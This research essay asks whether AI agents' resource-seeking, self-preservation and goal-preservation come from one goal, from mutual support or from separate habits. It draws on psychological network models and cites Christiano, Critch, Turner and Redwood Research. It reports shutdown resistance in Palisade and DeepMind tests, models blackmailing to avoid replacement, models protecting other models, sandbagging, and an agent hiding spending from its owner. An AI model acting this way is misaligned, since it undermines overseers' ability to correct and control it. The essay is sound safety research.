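Developers usually freeze a language model's weights when they release it. Suppose training left the shop's agent with a habit of renting spare servers. The owner empties the agent's account, deletes its notes and switches it off for a month. When the agent is switched back on, it still has the habit because its weights haven't changed, so the habit didn't need a loop of subgoals to keep it going.

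A loop can therefore explain why a tendency lasts only if tendencies can change or some instances can replace others. Otherwise, the links among money, operation and aims determine only whether the agent can act on its tendencies. For example, a bankrupt agent with a habit of renting servers can't rent any, but it will keep the habit until somebody retrains it. We would expect the same if the habit were unrelated to the rest of the cluster.

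An agent's behaviour can still change when its weights are frozen, though, and there are commercial reasons to give agents more memory. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* points out that nobody wants to pay a model to work out the same thing twice, or risk its failing the second time. Users also like assistants that remember their preferences. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* warns that memory could cause a model that schemes against its developers only in certain contexts to do so everywhere. If so, a loop could matter in more systems.

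An experimenter can at least find out where a tendency is stored by clearing the agent's notes and context while leaving its weights alone. If the tendency survives, the weights are enough to sustain it. If it disappears, it depended on something in the notes or context. That wouldn't establish a loop, since a single stray instruction could have produced the tendency. To show a loop, the experimenter would also have to vary the agent's money or running time and see whether its later notes made it more acquisitive.

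### Influence-seekers and the production web

The closest published ideas are about systems larger than a single agent. In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) describes patterns that seek to expand their own influence, such as organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Once these patterns appear, they tend to gain influence, and they can dominate a complicated system unless competition or deliberate suppression stops them. He thinks machine learning could produce such patterns, because performing well in training would help an influence-seeking policy gain influence.

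Influence-seeking policies would be hard to remove. If people gave more influence to systems that seemed nice, an influence-seeker's best strategy would be to seem nice. Suppression works only while the people or programs doing it understand more than the influence-seekers do. Once they lose that advantage, an influence-seeker might gain more influence by taking over the system meant to control it. Christiano doesn't claim to know how often such policies would arise. Because training changes models gradually, it might give them roughly the right aims before they were sophisticated enough to profit from seeking influence.

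This is a feedback loop, and it could run inside one computer or across a whole economy. But it involves a single quantity, influence, which helps to produce more of itself, and Christiano doesn't divide influence into resources, survival and stable aims that support one another. His patterns also seek influence from the start, and he expects that many different goals could lead them to do so. The single-goal account could therefore be true of every influence-seeking policy. Christiano comes close to the mutual-support account when he suggests that the larger system could end up behaving as if it wanted power, even if no one had given it that goal.

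Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) moves further from individual goals by describing processes that tend to run their course whichever agents carry out the steps. Critch's everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people can lead at different times.

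Critch's main example is the "production web". Companies adopt software that does the work of managers, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies trade materials, construction and manufacturing with one another until they need nothing from anyone else. People benefit from cheap goods for a while. By the time they realise that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them, and the factories are well defended. He retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating themselves to avoid losing business to digital currencies. Each version ends the same way because competitive pressure to produce acts as a control loop.

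The web links separate firms: one firm's steel goes into another's factory, which may make machines for a third. Any one firm could go bankrupt without bringing down the rest. A drive in the shop's agent would be more fragile, because the money, the server and the instructions all belong to one system, and the loop ends if that system does. An owner could weaken the agent's loop by taking away its wallet. For the web, Critch suggests reducing competitive pressure across an industry as well as giving each AI system better preferences.

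Goal preservation also plays little part in the production web. Critch describes the firms' real objectives as large, opaque networks of parameters that earlier training tuned for productive business. The web could presumably survive if these objectives changed, as long as the firms continued to produce. Competition doesn't fully explain why the owners lose out, because a firm that still served its shareholders could produce just as much and hand them the proceeds. The owners must also lose control for some reason, perhaps because boards stop checking decisions in order to keep up with their rivals.

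### Is it simply a goal of persisting?

Suppose an agent gathers money, keeps itself running and protects its instructions, and keeps doing all three after its original job has disappeared. A sceptic could say that it has an ordinary final goal, which is to persist. The single-goal account would then still explain all three subgoals.

Whether this objection is right depends on what counts as a goal. If a goal is any condition that a system tends to maintain, the objection is true by definition, but then a thermostat has goals too, and a thermostat will keep signalling a broken boiler to switch on. The single-goal account was informative because it predicted a more flexible agent, one that gives up a subgoal when it stops being useful and looks for a substitute when the subgoal is blocked.

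An experimenter could therefore block the system's usual means and see whether it finds new ones. Suppose the hosting company stops accepting the shop agent's payments. If only a restart script and an automatic payment were keeping the agent running, it will soon shut down. If the agent is trying to keep itself running, it should look for another host or ask somebody for help.

Critch prefers not to call his processes agents, but he suggests a similar requirement for readers who want to. The process must tend to keep functioning when somebody interferes with one of the agents it runs on. This test is too easy for our purposes, because a network of self-copying servers might survive the loss of one machine just by having others, without finding any new means.

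Competent language models make the test difficult in another way. A model instructed to pay a bill may try a second payment method when the first fails, even if it has no interest in its own future. This would show that it was pursuing payment, but it could do that without a unified goal. A test that made the subgoals conflict would reveal more. Suppose the agent can stay running only if it spends all its savings. If its final goal is to keep running, it should spend them. If it instead has separate habits of saving and staying on, which normally support each other, it might hold on to the money until the server shuts down.

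The OpenLife agents changed their methods when the usual ones failed. After mass posting attracted little interest and platforms blocked their attempts to earn money, they turned to more distinctive writing, better-suited platforms and building relationships. The researchers had designed the agents around their own persistence, so this apparent pursuit of a goal is unsurprising. Even so, Masumori and colleagues found that a model good at solving problems people give it is much worse at finding and solving problems that would help it persist.

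A population can also find new means without any of its members looking for them. If a hundred copies inherit slightly different habits and the hosting company changes its rules, the few whose habits suit the new rules will survive and multiply. An observer who saw only the total number of copies might conclude that the population had worked out a solution. To show that an individual agent has a goal of persisting, the experimenter has to block that agent's current means of persisting and see whether it finds new ones. If it does, and also sacrifices its other subgoals when survival requires it, the sceptic is right that this goal now holds the cluster together. Mutual support might still explain how the agent acquired the goal.

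## When a loop of subgoals can sustain itself

Suppose the owner pays $100 into the shop agent's account and never adds more. Every dollar the agent spends on running brings in 60 cents, so it spends the $100 and earns $60, spends that and earns $36, and continues until it has spent $250 in total and has nothing left. The agent stops even though money and continued operation support each other. If every dollar brought in $1.10, it could keep running until it ran out of customers.

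Tendencies can weaken in the same way. New notes crowd out old ones, developers retrain models, and owners replace one instance with another. The cluster can last without a goal behind it only if the links between its members restore each tendency at least as fast as these changes weaken it.

### Abilities that help one another

People who do well on one sort of cognitive test tend to do well on others, and psychologists have usually put this down to a single factor, general intelligence. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues showed that the pattern could arise without one. In their mutualism model, abilities help one another to develop. A better short-term memory helps a child to learn strategies, for instance, and better strategies let the child use that memory more efficiently. The equation comes from ecology, where it describes species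 that benefit from each other's presence:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is a person's level of ability i, aᵢ sets how fast it grows, and Kᵢ is the level it would reach by itself. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i, and the sum runs over all the other abilities.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. They drew every limit K independently, so a person with a high limit for memory was no more likely to have a high limit for language. When they set all the M values to zero, the final abilities were uncorrelated. When they set them to 0.05, the correlations rose to about 0.5. They got similar correlations when they set M back to zero and made each person's limits similar to one another, as a single underlying factor would. So if we found the three subgoals together in many AI systems, we couldn't tell from that which account was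 right.

If mental abilities help each other grow, two people can do equally well for different reasons. One may have started with an unusually high limit for memory and the other with a high limit for language. Two AI agents could likewise end up with equally strong clusters of subgoals, one because it started out rich and the other because nobody switched it off for a year.

But this model explains why abilities go together, which is a different matter from how they could keep themselves going. At equilibrium, each ability equals its own limit plus the help it receives. If all 16 have a limit of 3 and every M is 0.05, then

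x = 3 + 15 × 0.05 × x = 3 + 0.75x

and x = 12. Mutual help has made every ability four times as large, but each is still a multiple of its limit. Halve the limits and the abilities fall to 6. Bring the limits close to zero and the abilities nearly disappear. The shop's agent is in the same position when it earns 60 cents on the dollar, because the loop stretches the owner's $100 without replacing it.

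Increasing the help doesn't solve this. As M approaches 1/15, the equilibrium grows without limit, and beyond 1/15 there is no equilibrium. In general, the equilibrium is stable only if every eigenvalue of the matrix of M values is smaller than 1 in size. The largest eigenvalue, here 15 × M, is the factor by which a change is multiplied each time it passes through the whole set of links. Van der Maas and colleagues quote the ecologist Robert May, who called the runaway case an "orgy of mutual benefaction".

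A loop of subgoals can hold itself at a steady level without outside help if mutual support outweighs decay over some range and then levels off. This is plausible for software, since once an agent can pay to run all day, more money can't make it run longer. Support may also be weak at low levels, because half a hosting fee buys no hosting. In that case, the loop needs something to start it.

### Symptoms that outlast their cause

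In Borsboom's network theory, a mental disorder requires a loop of symptoms that can sustain itself. Depression might begin with the death of a partner, and its symptoms could then keep each other active long afterward. This persistence after the original cause has gone is called hysteresis. Borsboom thinks normal grief can look exactly like depression for a while but fades because the links between the symptoms are too weak to sustain them.

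Cramer, van Borkulo and colleagues (2016), in *Major Depression as a Complex Dynamic System*, simulated this with 14 symptoms, each either on or off. At every step, the probability that a symptom is on is

P(on) = 1/(1 + e^(b − A))

where b is the symptom's threshold and A is the total influence on it from stress and from symptoms that were on a step earlier. They estimated the thresholds and links from a survey of 8,973 twins, then multiplied every link by a connectivity parameter, c.

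Cramer and colleagues began without stress. With c at 0.8, as many as seven symptoms sometimes appeared together, but they soon cleared up. With c at 2, symptoms spread through the network and it never recovered. They then raised and lowered the stress in small steps. In the weakly connected network, the number of symptoms rose and fell smoothly. In the strongly connected one, symptoms appeared abruptly when stress reached about 2 and didn't clear until it had fallen to about −4. Removing the stress that caused the episode therefore wasn't enough to end it without a push in the opposite direction.

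Strong links don't always trap a network so completely. *Modeling vulnerability and intervention targets in the Borderline Personality Disorder system* describes a similar simulation, in which activity in the strongly connected network fell from about 70 points to 19 as stress declined, then to zero as stress declined further. In the weaker networks, raising and lowering stress had very similar effects.

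### Three tendencies and one goal

The following example puts a final goal and mutual support into one equation. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in an AI system.

Take three tendencies, to acquire resources, to keep running and to preserve goals, and treat them all alike. Each has a strength x and decays at rate 1. Each receives a constant push g from a final goal, as well as support that depends on m, the average strength of the other two:

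dx/dt = −x + g + s·m²/(m² + 0.25)

The coupling strength, s, is the most support a tendency can get. The fraction that s multiplies is tiny when m is small, reaches one half when m is 0.5, and then levels off towards 1.

Suppose there is no goal, so g = 0, and all three tendencies are equally strong. They stop changing when x = s·x²/(x² + 0.25). One solution is x = 0. Any others satisfy

x² − s·x + 0.25 = 0

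which has real solutions only if s is at least 1. With s = 1.25, they are 0.25 and 1. The lower one is a tipping point. If the tendencies start just below 0.25, they decay to nothing, and if they start just above it, they climb to 1 and stay there. With s = 0.8, decay always wins and only 0 remains.

The tendencies start at zero and settle after a goal is switched on. The table shows where they settle, what happens if someone then removes the goal, and what happens if the goal stays but someone holds one tendency at zero. In the common-cause row, the tendencies are not coupled, and a stronger goal alone raises them.

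| | With the goal | After removing the goal | The other two, with one held at zero and the goal still on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong coupling (s = 1.25, g = 0.1) | 1.15 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Weak coupling (s = 0.8, g = 0.1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Common cause (s = 0, g = 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When coupling is strong, the goal is needed only to push the tendencies past the tipping point. A push, g, of a little over 0.05 starts them. Bringing them down again through g alone would mean lowering it to about −0.14, perhaps by training against all three tendencies at once. Cramer and colleagues found the same hysteresis in a much larger system.

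Before the goal arrives, the strongly and weakly coupled systems are both at zero, so nobody could tell them apart by watching. Borsboom similarly points out that a patient with a strongly connected network may have no symptoms while medication suppresses them, but still be vulnerable. An AI agent that shows no power-seeking in a short trial could also have links strong enough to sustain it if something started it.

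The last column gives the result of a knock-out test, which suppresses one member of the cluster to see whether the others fall. In the common-cause case, the others don't change at all. When the members are coupled, the others fall almost as far with weak coupling as with strong, so the test detects coupling but doesn't show whether the loop can sustain itself, whereas removing the goal does.

If the goal has already gone, a knock-out is more drastic. The two remaining tendencies now average their support with a zero, so each settles where

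x = s·x²/(x² + 1)

This has a positive solution only if s is at least 2. With s = 1.25, three tendencies can sustain one another, but if the experimenter suppresses one, the other two collapse. With s = 2.5, the other two drop from about 2.4 to 2 and survive. The collapse at s = 1.25 also depends on the experimenter keeping up the suppression for long enough. If the experimenter releases the third tendency immediately, the other two are still strong enough to revive it, and all three return to 1.

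### What makes the coupling strong or weak

In this simplified model, the coupling strength s is the effect of tendencies on states multiplied by the effect of states on tendencies. If these effects are 2.5 and 0.5, s is 1.25. Halving either one reduces s to about 0.63, which is too little to sustain the loop.

If either effect is zero, so is s. An agent with frozen weights and no memory between sessions has an s of zero, however much it earns.

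Some links also do harm. If the shop's agent rents so many servers that the owner notices the bill, the owner may shut it down, so acquiring resources makes continued operation less likely. Suppose the helpful links are worth 1.25 and the owner's reaction subtracts 0.45, following the same curve. Then s is 0.8 and the cluster can't outlast its goal. An agent that rented its servers discreetly would avoid this reaction. If the owner read the bills only once a quarter, the agent could also look self-sustaining for three months.

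*A Dynamic Systems Model of Cognitive and Language Growth* (van Geert, 1991) had already described mental development as a mixture of supportive and competitive links. Van der Maas and colleagues give chess as an example of competition, since it may take up so much time that a player can't become an expert in anything else. When they let the M values vary so that about 5% were negative, the abilities in their model still correlated positively, and the general pattern held even with nearly 20% negative. But 16 abilities have 240 links, while a loop of three subgoals has only six, so one harmful link could do much more damage there.

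Borsboom sorts treatments into those that change a symptom directly, those that remove an outside trigger, and those that weaken the links between symptoms. In the example with s = 1.25, removing the trigger (the goal) comes too late to help. Suppressing one tendency works if the suppression lasts, but the system remains vulnerable afterwards. Reducing s below 1 makes all the tendencies fade once the goal is gone and prevents them from sustaining themselves again. For much the same reason, Borsboom expects successful treatment to combine weakening the links with treating the symptoms directly.

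### Telling the accounts apart

A cluster that survives the removal of its goal could still be three separate habits, each persisting for its own reasons. Knocking out one subgoal while the goal is present also gives an ambiguous result, because a planner that sought money only to buy backups may stop seeking it once backups are impossible. The most informative experiment is therefore to remove the goal first and then interfere with the cluster, although it would be hard to confirm that the goal was gone.

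| Intervention | Single-goal account | Mutual-support account | Separate-behaviours account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the final goal | All three fade | All three last, if coupling is strong enough | Each lasts or fades by itself |
| After that, hold one tendency down | Nothing remains to affect | The others weaken or collapse | The others stay as they were |
| Cut the links between them instead | Nothing remains to affect | All three fade | Nothing changes |
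| With no goal and all three at zero, hold one tendency up | Only that one rises | The others rise, and last if coupling is strong enough | Only that one rises |

In the last of these interventions, it matters when the experimenter measures the tendencies. In the worked example with s = 0.8, holding one tendency at 1 raises the others to about 0.57, which an experimenter might mistake for a self-sustaining loop. All three fall to zero once the experimenter stops holding the first. Spillover, the change in one trait when someone trains or prompts a different one, is therefore evidence of coupling, but a self-sustaining loop has to continue after the training or prompting stops.

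Real systems may fall between the columns. For example, a cluster's coupling might be slightly too weak to sustain it without some support from a goal. Removing the goal would end the cluster, as the single-goal account predicts, but a knock-out would show that the members had also been supporting each other.

### Tests in people

Researchers have tested rival accounts of this kind on human intelligence, though by observing people and not by intervening. Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, tested the vocabulary and abstract reasoning of 785 people aged 14 to 24. They tested 566 of them again about a year and a half later. For each ability, they modelled the change between the two tests as

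change in ability 1 = β × starting level of ability 1 + γ × starting level of ability 2

where γ is the coupling. If a single general factor drives both abilities, neither should directly affect the other. According to another theory, known as investment theory, reasoning helps people acquire knowledge but vocabulary doesn't improve reasoning. Mutualism predicts a positive γ in both directions.

Kievit and colleagues found that people with larger vocabularies improved more in reasoning, and that people who reasoned better improved more in vocabulary. The mutualism model fitted the data far better than its rivals, even allowing for its extra complexity. But the couplings were modest, with standardised values of about 0.20 and 0.14, so starting vocabulary explained about 4% of the differences in reasoning gains, and starting reasoning about 2% of the differences in vocabulary gains. They used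 only two tests on two occasions, and they acknowledge that abilities they didn't measure might be driving changes in both. They think a general factor and mutualism probably operate together.

This is decent evidence that abilities affect each other's growth, which a pure common-cause account rules out. It is much weaker evidence on whether a loop can sustain itself, because nobody removed whatever else was helping these young people learn. Researchers could easily repeat the study with AI agents by measuring their three tendencies, measuring again later, and testing whether the level of one predicts changes in another.

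There is less evidence that real patients get stuck in the way the simulations suggest. *Major depressive disorder as a nonlinear dynamic system* notes that several researchers had proposed two stable states in depression, but that nobody had yet investigated the idea systematically in patients. Slower recovery from small disturbances is an indirect sign that a system is close to a tipping point. Cramer and colleagues saw this slowing in their simulation shortly before each jump, and they cite a study that found something similar in a single patient. The hysteresis in their simulation also depends on the value they chose for c. They took the relative strengths of the links from the twins' answers, then decided to double them all.

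### Objections to the network theory

Another weakness of the twin analysis is that Cramer and colleagues estimated links from differences between people, then used them to simulate changes within one person. *The Network Theory of Psychiatric Disorders* objects to this kind of inference because a relation that holds across a population needn't hold within any individual. For example, richer AI agents might be more protective of themselves even if giving a particular agent more money didn't make it more so. Some psychiatric researchers now follow individuals over time, which partly answers the objection, but such studies were still a minority when the critique appeared in 2021.

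A hidden common cause is harder to exclude. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but tampering with the barometer won't prevent the storm. Borsboom replies that many pairs of symptoms remain associated after researchers control for all the other symptoms, which he calls indirect evidence of causal links. But an unmeasured cause could still produce such associations. In AI agents, general competence is an obvious candidate, since a more capable model may be better at earning money, staying online and protecting its files.

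Experiments could settle the matter, but *The Network Theory of Psychiatric Disorders* doubts that anyone can change one symptom without directly affecting others. Suppose researchers use a peer support group to encourage patients to take their medication, then look for an effect on mood. The group's company and activities might improve mood directly. Researchers could accept interventions that affect several things at once, but the results would be harder to interpret. Some symptoms also overlap. Low mood and loss of pleasure may be too similar for anyone to change one without changing the other, in which case it makes little sense to say that one causes the other.

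Borsboom admits his theory may be too simple in treating each listed symptom as a separate part of the network. He defends this as a starting point that researchers can revise as data come in. He also thinks the theory suits disorders with a clear onset, such as depression and phobias, better than ones that develop slowly, such as autism.

Unlike psychiatrists studying patients, experimenters can make a hundred copies of one AI agent, give half of them more money, and keep everything else the same. This would show how money affects that particular agent, rather than only a pattern across a population of agents, and would rule out most hidden common causes.

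Overlap could be worse here than in psychiatry, though. When an agent copies itself to a second server, it gains computing power, makes its survival more likely and saves its current instructions somewhere new. A researcher who counted this act towards all three tendencies would see them rise and fall together even if there were no links between them. To avoid this, the researcher could offer the agent extra computing power that it can't use to run itself, a backup with no spare capacity, and a way to lock its instructions that does nothing to keep it running. The researcher could then record separately how hard the agent tries to get each of them.

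## Separate behaviours with no drive joining them

A researcher who kept the three tendencies apart that carefully might find that they were unrelated. Suppose the shop's agent learned to rent bigger servers because coding exercises ran faster on them. It learned from system administrators to write restart scripts, which they set up for nearly everything they run. It saves its instructions out of the owner's reach because many tutorials recommend keeping a backup where users can't overwrite it. Each behaviour would then be a habit with its own history, and the agent would have had it without the other two, though an owner who discovered all three at once would probably suspect a plan.

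*Stated values, revealed habits*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends thinking about language models in roughly this way. Researchers often treat a model's usual choices as a sign of its preferences or values, which the post considers misleading. A habit can be strong without serving any preference, and may appear only when something in the prompt triggers it.

### Rewarding power-seeking one task at a time

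Alex Turner, who worked on the theorems about optimal policies, argues in *Intrinsic power-seeking* that an AI might come to seek power for its own sake. People train agents to finish tasks reliably without supervision, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Many tasks go better with more money, computing power or access, so an agent that completes them will often seek some kind of power along the way, and training will repeatedly reward those actions. Turner thinks there is a decent chance that the strengthened parts of the network will end up making the AI seek power for itself, and not only for the user's job.

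In Turner's mildest example, an agent reserves slightly more computing power than its experiments need, just in case. No single reservation looks like part of a plan. In a more dangerous example, the agent copies itself as a precaution and describes this in its written reasoning as a service to the user. Turner predicts that agents will seek power in situations unlike their training, but in ways that don't seem to be part of a larger plan.

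One reader said this still sounded instrumental, though an agent might tend to seek too much power because the strategy had worked so often. Another thought that keeping something in reserve was ordinary prudence, like buying insurance. In most situations, a habit and a prudent policy lead to the same actions. They differ when the agent can tell that extra resources are useless, because an agent with a well-rewarded habit might keep collecting them.

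Turner's argument supports the separate-behaviours account only if the agent generalises narrowly. If training produced a general liking for power, that liking would be a final goal that could lead the agent to seek both resources and survival, as in the single-goal account. If training instead strengthened one part of the network for reserving servers and another for staying online, no goal would connect them. Turner's argument doesn't show which outcome is more likely.

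This account also has trouble explaining goal preservation. Many tasks reward an agent for getting more computing power, but few reward it for preventing the person who wrote its instructions from changing them. Developers usually reward agents for following the newest instruction instead.

### Kludges, fitness-seekers and schemers

Developers choose between models mostly by how they behave, so several quite different sets of motives could get through training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* summarises a theory of how this happens, called the behavioural selection model. In this theory, a motivation leads to actions, the actions earn reward, and the reward makes training keep the motivation, which then influences what the AI does after release. A motivation is fit if it leads to actions that get it kept.

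Redwood Research describes three families of very fit motivations:

- A fitness-seeker wants influence after release, or something close to it in the chain, such as reward.
- A schemer wants something that this influence would bring about, so it behaves well in training as a means.
- A kludge, the programmer's word for a clumsy assembly that works, is a collection of other motivations that happen to add up to fit behaviour.

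A kludge is what the separate-behaviours account needs. Suppose developers start with many variants of the shop's agent. Half rent spare servers, half write restart scripts and half save their instructions, and the three habits are independent. A variant with none of them finishes 40% of its jobs. Each habit multiplies that rate by 1.25, so a variant with all three finishes 78%. In every round, the developers keep variants in proportion to the jobs they finish. After n rounds, the share of variants with any particular habit is

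1.25ⁿ/(1.25ⁿ + 1)

or about 90% after ten rounds. About 74% of the variants then have all three habits, compared with 12.5% at the start.

No habit in this example helps another, and no variant has a goal that all three serve. If an experimenter removed the restart habit from every variant, 90% would still rent servers and 90% would still save their instructions. On the mutual-support account, both figures should fall. Selection is a common cause of the three habits, but it acted in the past, and frozen weights preserve its results.

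The habits might also be more useful together. For instance, spare servers might only help an agent that keeps running. Selection would then favour variants with both habits, so the two would become correlated. But if the developers removed one, the other would stay in the weights until they trained the agent again.

Redwood Research gives a reason to doubt that training will favour kludges of separate habits. A single goal that applies everywhere gets strengthened in more situations than a habit that applies in only a few. A schemer has that advantage too, but it also has some reasoning about why it wants to be selected, which may weaken if it is never needed in training. The schemer could then turn into an influence-seeker, which wants influence over the AI's behaviour for its own sake.

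That would be an instrumental subgoal outliving its final goal, which is what the mutual-support account was meant to explain. It would need no help from other subgoals because training would go on rewarding it. It would also be hard to detect, even with the honest tests Redwood Research suggests, in which developers really offer an AI control of its own training inside an isolated container. An AI that wants reward on its current task should give itself the maximum and so reveal what it wants, but an AI that seeks influence should decline because it expects developers to remove a model that accepts.

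Redwood Research expects rote habits to be less coherent than these single goals when the AI is outside its usual circumstances. If the cluster is a kludge of such habits, its members should stop appearing together when an agent faces something its developers never trained it for.

### The dispute over shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, began testing how far resistance to shutdown depends on the prompt. It gave language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. It counted a run as resistance if the model still managed to answer later problems. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the three most capable of the thirteen models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

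When Palisade told the models to allow shutdown, the rate of resistance dropped to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies* reports that Grok 4 resisted in 97% of runs when Palisade put this instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar test and read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning. The team's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* concludes that the model was trying to finish what it took to be its main job. The user had asked it to solve the problems and to accept the shutdown, and it couldn't tell which mattered more. Sometimes it did nothing because it thought that was how to accept a shutdown. The team therefore rewrote the instructions to give shutdown priority and explain how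 to comply.

| Model and tester | Instructions about shutdown | Runs with resistance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4, Palisade | None | 93% |
| Grok 4, Palisade | Allow it | 72% |
| Grok 4, Palisade | Allow it even if this interferes with the task | 67% |
| Grok 4, Palisade | Put it above every other instruction | 2% |
| Grok 4, Palisade | Allow it (in the system prompt) | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind | None | 93% |
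| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind | Allow it | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind | Put it above every other instruction | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind | The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace it | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind | Original wording, but shutdown comes after the task | 0% |

The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because Google DeepMind counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure. That would include a run in which Gemini tried to hand in its answers early. Each Gemini figure comes from 1,000 runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all of their 500 runs once the instructions were clear.

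A strong drive to survive should have shown itself when Gemini learned that it was about to be wiped and replaced. It should also have survived the completion of the maths problems. Neither happened. And it's hard to see why a model that simply wanted to stay on would care so much whether an instruction came from the user or the system prompt. (Grok 4 may just have given more weight to the user, who had asked for the maths.)

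Palisade and Google DeepMind disagree less than the headlines suggested. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, Palisade thought that neither ambiguous instructions nor survival behaviour could fully explain the models' resistance to shutdown. A Palisade researcher has since agreed that much of the resistance comes from something like a drive to complete the task. Google DeepMind does not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation, and says that its own wording might fail in a different setting. When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clearer instructions in its own test, they worked less well than the ones it had written.

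The models may not have treated the threat as real, either. In a third of the runs where Gemini failed to comply under the original instructions, it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Among the failures that remained after it was asked to allow shutdown, the share rose to 89%. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* warns that conflicting instructions and hints in the setting can easily produce behaviour that looks interesting but reveals little about motives.

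*Why did my model do that* found a similar result in a second case, where models deliberately did badly at maths. It changed details of the situation to test whether self-preservation was the reason, and the results for R1 counted against that explanation. The researchers got the same results with o3 but trusted them less because they couldn't read its full reasoning. A commenter also disputed that confusion explained o3's behaviour.

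### A new goal with every prompt

A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that instrumental convergence, not ambiguity, explained the models' behaviour. In the commenter's view, the models had noticed that staying on would help with their task, which is all that instrumental convergence requires, and they complied later only because an explicit order outweighed that reason. Developers can't write an order against every harmful action that might be useful.

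Someone who defended the results distinguished narrow from general instrumental convergence. In narrow convergence, a model resists shutdown because of its current task. General convergence would mean that training had led the model to try to preserve itself whenever it has the choice. The defender thought that narrow convergence and a willingness to follow instructions explained everything in the test. The critic replied that a model would only have to think harder to realise that staying on is useful for most other tasks.

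If only narrow convergence occurs, the single-goal account may be true of each run and the separate-behaviours account true of the model. An agent might resist shutdown on Monday to finish some maths, then take extra computing power on Tuesday to run a simulation. Each action serves a goal that comes from the prompt and disappears with it, and nothing connects Monday's behaviour to Tuesday's.

Researchers could find a cluster of behaviours across their results even if no single run contained that cluster. InstrumentalEval, for example, has 76 scenarios in six categories, including avoiding shutdown, gaining extra access and self-replication. A model answers each scenario once. If it seeks extra access in one scenario and avoids shutdown in another, both responses count towards the same overall rate.

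Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, used InstrumentalEval to measure the effect of a short addition to the prompt. One addition told the models to put uninterrupted completion of their objective first and keep control of the resources they needed. Another forbade deception, resisting shutdown, self-replication and similar acts. A separate model judged that the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 Instruct proposed or endorsed such acts in 81.69% of its answers with the first addition and 2.82% with the second. Qwen3 models without instruction training changed less, with the larger one falling from 60% to about 25%. The prompt had a large effect, but none of these figures is the rate with neither addition. Because the second addition named the behaviours, their falling together doesn't mean they were connected.

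*SchemeArena* (2026) separated the effect of a goal from the effect of pressure. Scheming rates rose sharply when the prompt included an explicit long-term goal, to between 74% and 81% in the four models tested, all more than a year old by then. Because the prompt supplied a goal, this result fits the single-goal account at least as well as it fits the idea that scheming is a separate behaviour that a prompt switches on.

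### Resistance without an unfinished task

Some results are harder to explain as attempts to finish a task. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* contrasts the shutdown tests with Anthropic's experiments, in which models blackmailed a fictional manager. The threat of replacement alone sometimes led to blackmail, and models still resorted to it when Anthropic added safety warnings to the prompt. In Palisade's experiments, models also resisted more often when the researchers told them they would never run again, according to TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* (2025). Gemini showed no such effect, but its instructions had already made clear that shutdown took priority.

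Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports a Google DeepMind team's finding that scheming for self-preservation nearly vanished when prompts didn't stress the goal's importance. The team also found that businesses almost never write prompts that do. But the article also describes a study by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, who left out such language and still saw models protect *other* models from shutdown. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 99.7% of trials when it had a history of friendly dealings with the other model.

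Saving a colleague doesn't help a model finish its own work or keep itself running, so narrow convergence can't easily explain this behaviour. A habit of loyalty, perhaps learned from human stories and triggered by the friendly history, would explain it without any drive for power. But one can invent a habit for almost any result, so the separate-behaviours account explains nothing unless its defenders say in advance which cues should produce which behaviour.

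### What would count against separate habits

If the prompt triggers each behaviour, changing the wording, the task and the setting should make it come and go. An agent that sought resources, avoided shutdown and protected its aims across many unrelated settings, with no goal in the prompt to recommend any of them, would be hard to explain this way. *Existential Indifference* (2026) describes a promising test for one of these three behaviours. A model with no unfinished task to protect decides whether new software should replace old. It is cast as the old system in one version and the new system in another. The model shows bias if it invents costs of switching when it would be replaced but dismisses the same costs when it would be the replacement.

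Persistence alone wouldn't show that a drive joins the behaviours, because a habit can also be broad. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on example answers that argued against shutdown by pointing to the loss of unfinished work and working relationships. Researchers then tested the models in 36 new scenarios, including replacement, migration to another system and being locked out. In one conversation, a judge gave a model 8 out of 10 for arguing clearly for its own continuation, though it neither refused nor deceived anyone. Training aimed at a single behaviour had carried over to a new conversation without anyone giving the model a wider interest in power.

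It would be stronger evidence if researchers altered only one behaviour and another changed too. For example, they could train an agent to gather spare computing power, using examples that never mention shutdown or changes of instruction, and then test whether it had become more protective of itself and its aims. If it had, that would be evidence against the behaviours being separate habits, but a shared goal could explain the result as easily as mutual support could.

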